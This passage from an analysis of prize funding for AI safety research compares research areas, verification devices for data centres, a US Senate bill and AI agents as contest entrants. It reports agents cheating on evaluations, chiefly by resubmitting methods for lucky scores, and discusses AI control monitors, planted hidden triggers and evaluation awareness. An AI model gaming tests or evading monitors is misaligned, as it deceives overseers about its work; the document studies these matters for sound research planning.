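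The comparison is a little unfair to the prize, because the sponsor pays nothing if nobody wins. If a $1 billion prize had a 10% chance of a winner, its expected cost would be $570 an hour. The author points out that an unclaimed prize could damage a young field's reputation, and that the cost per hour would hardly matter if somebody solved a problem worth $1 billion.

### Where the estimate is weakest

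The estimate of 7 million hours is a poor starting point because it treats all the work since 2000 as if the prizes had caused it. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, published in 1859, for over a century before Clay offered a $1 million prize for it. The estimate also assumes that the other six problems attracted as much work as P versus NP, which is one of the best known.

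Oliver Zhang, who had seen how the Center for AI Safety's prizes worked, told the author that the Millennium Prizes benefit from their prestige among mathematicians. An alignment prize would have to earn that prestige. The author agreed, lowered the assessment somewhat without recalculating it, and suggested that existing alignment contests would be a better baseline.

The latent-knowledge contest is one candidate for a larger prize. It paid $274,000 and drew 197 proposals. If the average proposal took 20 hours, which is only a guess, the sponsor paid about $70 an hour. That is a good price, but the total was fewer than 4,000 hours, and many entrants worked on the same few ideas. Nobody knows whether a sponsor could buy 40 times as many hours on similar terms.

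The estimate also fits badly with the lottery contest model, in which many rivals together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. At $150 an hour, 175,000 hours cost $26 million, less than 3% of a $1 billion prize. Entrants would do so little only if they thought nobody was likely to win, or if they couldn't afford to work unpaid. Raising the prize would be an expensive way to deal with either problem. A clearer question would help with the first, and staged payments with the second.

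### The missing question

The study concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of a "Billion Dollar Question", or a set of smaller ones. A suitable question would have to be important, hard, and possible for outsiders to work on without first adopting the views of a particular group of alignment researchers. Success would also have to be obvious, because entrants have little reason to spend years on a problem if winning depends on whether a few particular researchers like the answer.

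Before its collapse, the Future Fund had suggested some candidates for prizes. One was to work out how every part of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014, does its job. Another was to make an image-recognition system almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without reducing its ordinary accuracy. This second goal is much closer to a win condition because attackers can test the system. For the GoogLeNet prize, the sponsor would have to decide when an explanation was complete.

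Before anyone offered a large prize for a question, the author wanted nearly all alignment researchers to accept it, potential entrants to like it, and a sceptic to try to find fault with it. Near-consensus may be unrealistic in a field where the judges of one contest put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 50%. The author's more practical advice is to favour several smaller problems over one large one, and engineering problems over theory, since people can usually agree on whether a machine worked.

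### Delaney's ranking of research fields

In his July 2026 essay, Delaney asks which fields already have such questions. He ranks verifying computing use first because people know which devices would help and can specify them in detail.

He puts AI control in the middle. This is research on how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Entrants might build a monitor from a weak model, within a fixed computing budget, and test whether it catches a stronger model that researchers have trained to misbehave. The fixed budget is a good idea because it would prevent Netflix's problem of a winning system too elaborate to use. But like the trojan contests, this one would test only misbehaviour that the organisers had planted.

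Delaney thinks some interpretability problems would suit a prize, and gives Jane Street's hidden triggers as an example. He also says the field changes direction quickly, citing the decline of sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name. A prize for finding a hidden behaviour by any method would have stayed relevant longer than a prize for better sparse autoencoders, because it doesn't depend on one technique.

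Delaney is pessimistic about writing a technical win condition for alignment. A sponsor could promise billions of dollars to whoever solves it, and pay only when a varied panel of safety researchers was almost certain that somebody had. He thinks one big prize at the end is not the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. He also considers annual awards and best-paper prizes at major conferences, perhaps open only to people outside the leading AI companies, because he expects cash to motivate them more. The evidence for recognition prizes like these is relatively good, but judging them would take a lot of experts' time.

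Policy comes last because it is harder to judge whether a policy idea is good than to have one.

### Buying devices that restrict data centres

Delaney's main example comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. The group's policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence, which Lawfare identifies as "AI 2040", includes refitting data centres so that they can run finished AI models (inference) but not train new ones. Most chips that do inference can also do training, according to the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If governments agreed to ban large training runs, they would therefore need a way to check companies' claims that they were using their chips only for inference.

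One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters, while inference mostly needs to send text in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else.

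If the outside connection carries 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. The same connection could carry over a million words of text every second.

Delaney suggests either a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets, or an advance market commitment for a set number of devices. Suppose a sponsor promises to buy 1,000 devices at $20,000 each, and a firm can make them for $10,000 each. The firm would earn $10 million before development costs. If development cost $4 million, the firm would need a chance of success above 40% to make the attempt worthwhile. The vaccine pilot only weakly supports this plan, because it bought a kind of product that firms already sold.

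The device would also be harder to specify than Delaney suggests. A determined developer could compress the corrections or send them less often. The 2025 report on mechanisms warns that advances in algorithms and distributed training could defeat many of the methods, and concludes that verifying a ban on large training runs "appears difficult". *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests further measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get round any one of them, if they could at all, and that governments might need about a year to put them in place.

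A sponsor could therefore pay a second group to attack the device. Anyone who trained a model through the restricted connection would earn a bounty, and the inventor would receive the last part of the prize only after the device had withstood a year of attacks. Surviving that year would be much better evidence of security than a demonstration by the inventor, although, as with ciphers, it wouldn't be proof.

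A single device also solves only part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records fingerprints of all the traffic into and out of a data centre without revealing the text. Others must still re-run the recorded work elsewhere to check that it matches, and search the building for secret communication devices. A prize could speed up development of the recorder, but the whole system would still have to wait for the other parts.

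Adoption is the biggest weakness. A purchase commitment guarantees a sale, but the sponsor cannot make data centres install what it has bought, and they have no reason to before governments reach an agreement. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the best reason to start anyway, arguing that research now can make a later agreement cheaper and reduce the security concerns about it. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could manage without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. If this is right, a sponsor might do more good by funding auditor training through grants.

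### Does paying later stretch the money?

Delaney also argues that prizes would suit people who have recently become rich from AI. They can keep their money invested while researchers work, and offer a larger reward later if the investments grow quickly. He thinks this could easily more than double what they can pay.

A reader of his essay objected that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researcher does. If everyone's money doubles in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today.

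The objection is easy to put into a formula. Let g be the yearly growth of the sponsor's money. Let d be the researcher's discount rate, which is the extra they would want for waiting a year. Over T years, waiting multiplies the reward's value to the researcher by:

((1 + g)/(1 + d))ᵀ

Suppose $1 million grows to $2 million in three years, about 26% a year. A researcher with a 10% discount rate would value the later payment at $1.5 million today, so waiting helps. At a 26% discount rate, waiting brings no gain. A researcher with a 40% rate would value the later payment at only about $730,000 and would rather have the $1 million now.

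Delaney may be right about researchers with secure jobs, who can afford to wait and probably can't buy shares in private AI companies, but he is probably wrong about those without savings, who may have to borrow or take other work in the meantime. Prizes are supposed to reach these poorer researchers when grant panels overlook them.

High returns usually come with high risk. Delaney advises sponsors to hold the money in a fund that is very unlikely to go bankrupt, which is sensible after FTX's collapse. But a fund invested in AI shares in the hope of doubling its money could lose much of it before the award, and careful entrants would take that risk into account.

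Delaney also favors waiting because more capable AI might help judge the entries, so experts would not have to read grant applications now. He adds that some researchers worry about how it would look to take money from employees of AI companies. Independent judges and clear criteria would reduce that worry but not remove it, and most alignment research still lacks clear criteria.

### The rolling hindsight prize

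Another reader proposed a "rolling hindsight" prize, which would pay people for whatever turned out to have made things go well. It would cover ten successive years of contributions, starting in 2027. Each year's work would be judged once a year for the next ten years, by a different jury each time. Each jury decision would award $10 million, to one winner or split among several projects. The 100 awards would total $1 billion, with payments starting in the second year, peaking at $100 million in the eleventh and ending in the twentieth.

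Repeated judging would help with work whose value takes time to appear, because a later jury could recognize a theory that an early jury had overlooked. Researchers would also find it harder to flatter jurors who had not yet been appointed. But the jurors would have to decide what "going well" means and who had caused it, which is much harder than judging a reaping machine. They might also give no credit to someone who prevented a disaster, because they would not see the disaster that was avoided.

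Delayed payment also makes the rolling prize worth less to researchers. Work done in the first year could win up to $100 million, paid in ten yearly installments. A researcher with a discount rate of 20% would value those payments at only about $42 million when doing the work. A sponsor whose investments grew by 20% a year would need to set aside the same amount, so neither would gain from the delay.

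The proposer suggested appointing jurors who were famous or had published enough for people to guess what they valued. That would give researchers something to aim for, but it would also let them write to please particular jurors. Open Philanthropy tried to prevent this by keeping its judges' names secret.

### Finding people to enter

Austin Chen, a co-founder of the forecasting site Manifold, replied to Delaney in August 2026. He likes prizes, especially purchase commitments, but thinks their supporters overestimate the importance of a large sum of money and underestimate the work of finding entrants. Organisers have to approach potential entrants, make it easy for them to take part and give them quick feedback. He thinks a book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten has been very good at finding talented writers, while some of Open Philanthropy's large essay prizes were less successful.

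His examples are anecdotes, but they agree with the farm-machinery records, in which offering more prizes drew more entrants but offering larger ones did not. Recruiting also costs money. *Contest for better AGI safety plans*, a proposal for a small competition, gives a minimum budget of $50,000 to $75,000, with only about a third going to prizes. Another $15,000 to $20,000 would pay someone to run the contest, including finding judges and seeking out promising entrants. A sponsor who offers a $10 million prize may be making a mistake by not spending money on recruiting entrants.

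Austin Chen also likes the idea of a "Nobel prize" for AI safety, in which a trusted panel would pick the year's best work in technical research, policy and other fields. He expects prestige to be the main reward. Chris Leong, another commenter, replied that money can help a new award gain prestige. Both could be right, since a large sum might attract press coverage for the first award, but the prestige of later awards would depend on whether researchers respected the panel's choices.

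### Large rewards and a bill in Congress

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) propose rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, for example in interpretability, to make progress on safety as lucrative as progress on capability. Such rewards would at least avoid paying companies to build powerful AI first. But they mention the idea only briefly, in a paper about whether to release models openly, and don't define a breakthrough. They also suggest that leading AI companies commit a share of their profits or research hours to safety, which would pay for work in advance and wouldn't require defining a breakthrough.

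The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill, would have the National Science Foundation run prizes in up to 16 categories, from health to space. One category covers problems of AI itself, including robustness, interpretability and safety. For each challenge, the foundation would have to publish a problem statement, success metrics and the procedure for checking entries. Each winner would receive at least $1 million, and a compulsory cancer challenge would pay at least $10 million per winner. Some prizes could exceed $50 million.

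The foundation could choose a safety challenge, but the bill would not require it to. The need for published metrics would favour subjects such as verification devices over alignment theory. The $1 million minimum would rule out small awards for partial ideas, such as most of the awards in the alignment contests. Winners would have to be American companies, citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude many of the Alignment Project's applicants, who came from 42 countries.

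The bill provides no money. The foundation could accept money from other agencies, companies and charities, but could not consider those contributions when choosing winners. An AI company could therefore help pay for a safety challenge and also enter it.

Congress has done little with the bill since a bipartisan group of senators introduced it on 9 February 2026. The Senate referred it to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee that day, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows no action since. The House version was still with the Science, Space, and Technology Committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*.

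Federal agencies are already running AI prizes. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality is offering $7.95 million, mainly for tools that analyse medical evidence (TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition*). The Department of Homeland Security is offering up to $999,990 for software that spots biological threats in genetic data, with blinded tests in the final round (ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). An agency with the money and a good question could probably start a safety prize now.

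### When AI agents can enter

Entering a research contest used to require people to do the work themselves. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that work AI agents can do. They had teams of five Claude agents try to reduce one fault at a time in a small language model. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip. They worked for up to 48 hours, using the methods' scores to choose what to try next.

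For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. A method that raised the score from 60% to 80%, for example, would have closed half the gap. They then took the geometric mean of the results from the three to five tests, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

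The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the methods chosen for further checks reduced the fault in simulated conversations and worked on larger models.

For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Two of the three authors also had ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

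Even so, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips. A student could afford that, which would remove one of the main barriers to entering a contest. But the sponsor could afford it too, and if it already has good tests, it may as well run the agents itself.

Entries produced by AI agents may also be very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own improved answers. If 100 teams used the same agents, the sponsor might receive 100 entries with the same idea.

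The tests would then become the scarce part. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so a prize for the best score on one benchmark would probably go to a method that worked only on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best ones. If people and agents divide the work this way, a sponsor should offer the prize for new tests, especially tests for rare faults that nobody can yet measure.

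Agents can also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though their monitor may have missed others. In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. If a worthless entry has a 2% chance of passing by chance, submitting it 100 times gives an 87% chance of passing at least once. A sponsor can limit the number of submissions and retest the apparent winner on new questions.

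Written proposals would be harder to control. If agents produced 20,000 plausible essays and each took 15 minutes to read, judging would take 5,000 hours. AI judges could discard the obvious failures, as Delaney hopes. But Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing tests because human judges may not notice an automated researcher's mistakes on problems that are harder to measure. AI judges could miss those mistakes too, and evaluation awareness could mislead both human and AI judges.

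### How the research areas compare

The table rates each area on the four features that make a past prize a useful guide. A rating of "High" favours a prize. The ratings are judgements, and new tests or an international agreement could change several of them.

| Research area | Can judges check success? | Might an unexpected person solve it? | Can entrants bear the cost? | Will anyone adopt the result? |
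|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding jailbreaks | High: the sponsor can repeat the attack | High: the Arena's best performer was a lawyer | High: attackers mostly need time | Medium: the company can block the attack but may miss variations |
| Devices for verifying computing use | High: engineers can measure speed and cost, and attackers can test the limits | Medium: the work needs hardware skills, but many firms have them | Medium: firms can finance a prototype, but small teams need staged payments | Low: data centres have no reason to install them before an agreement |
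| AI control | Medium: planted misbehaviour is easy to score but may differ from the real kind | Medium: outsiders can build monitors, but companies know their own systems better | High: the rules can cap computing costs | Medium: companies need monitors but will avoid slow or expensive ones |
| Interpretability | Medium: hidden triggers have known answers, but explanations do not | High: members of the public solved one of Jane Street's models | Medium: small open models are cheap to study, but large ones are not | Medium: developers could use it to find faults, but methods date quickly |
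| Reducing faults that tests can measure | Medium: tests give a score, but models may recognise them | Low: the sponsor can run the same agents as the entrants | High: a two-day search costs about $1,000 plus chips | Medium: developers must first repeat the result on their own models |
| Building safety benchmarks | Medium: a panel must judge quality, but it can check for errors | Medium: newcomers can enter, but established groups won several SafeBench prizes | Medium: many entrants need a research group's support | High: developers and government institutes need good tests |
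| Alignment theory | Low: only precise conjectures have a clear solution | High: past contests found able newcomers | Medium: one person can start, but years of work need a salary | Low: few results are ready to use in a product |
| Policy | Low: judges may not know for years whether an idea was good | Medium: ideas can come from many professions, but insiders know what governments can do | High: a proposal mostly takes time | Low: governments can ignore the winner |
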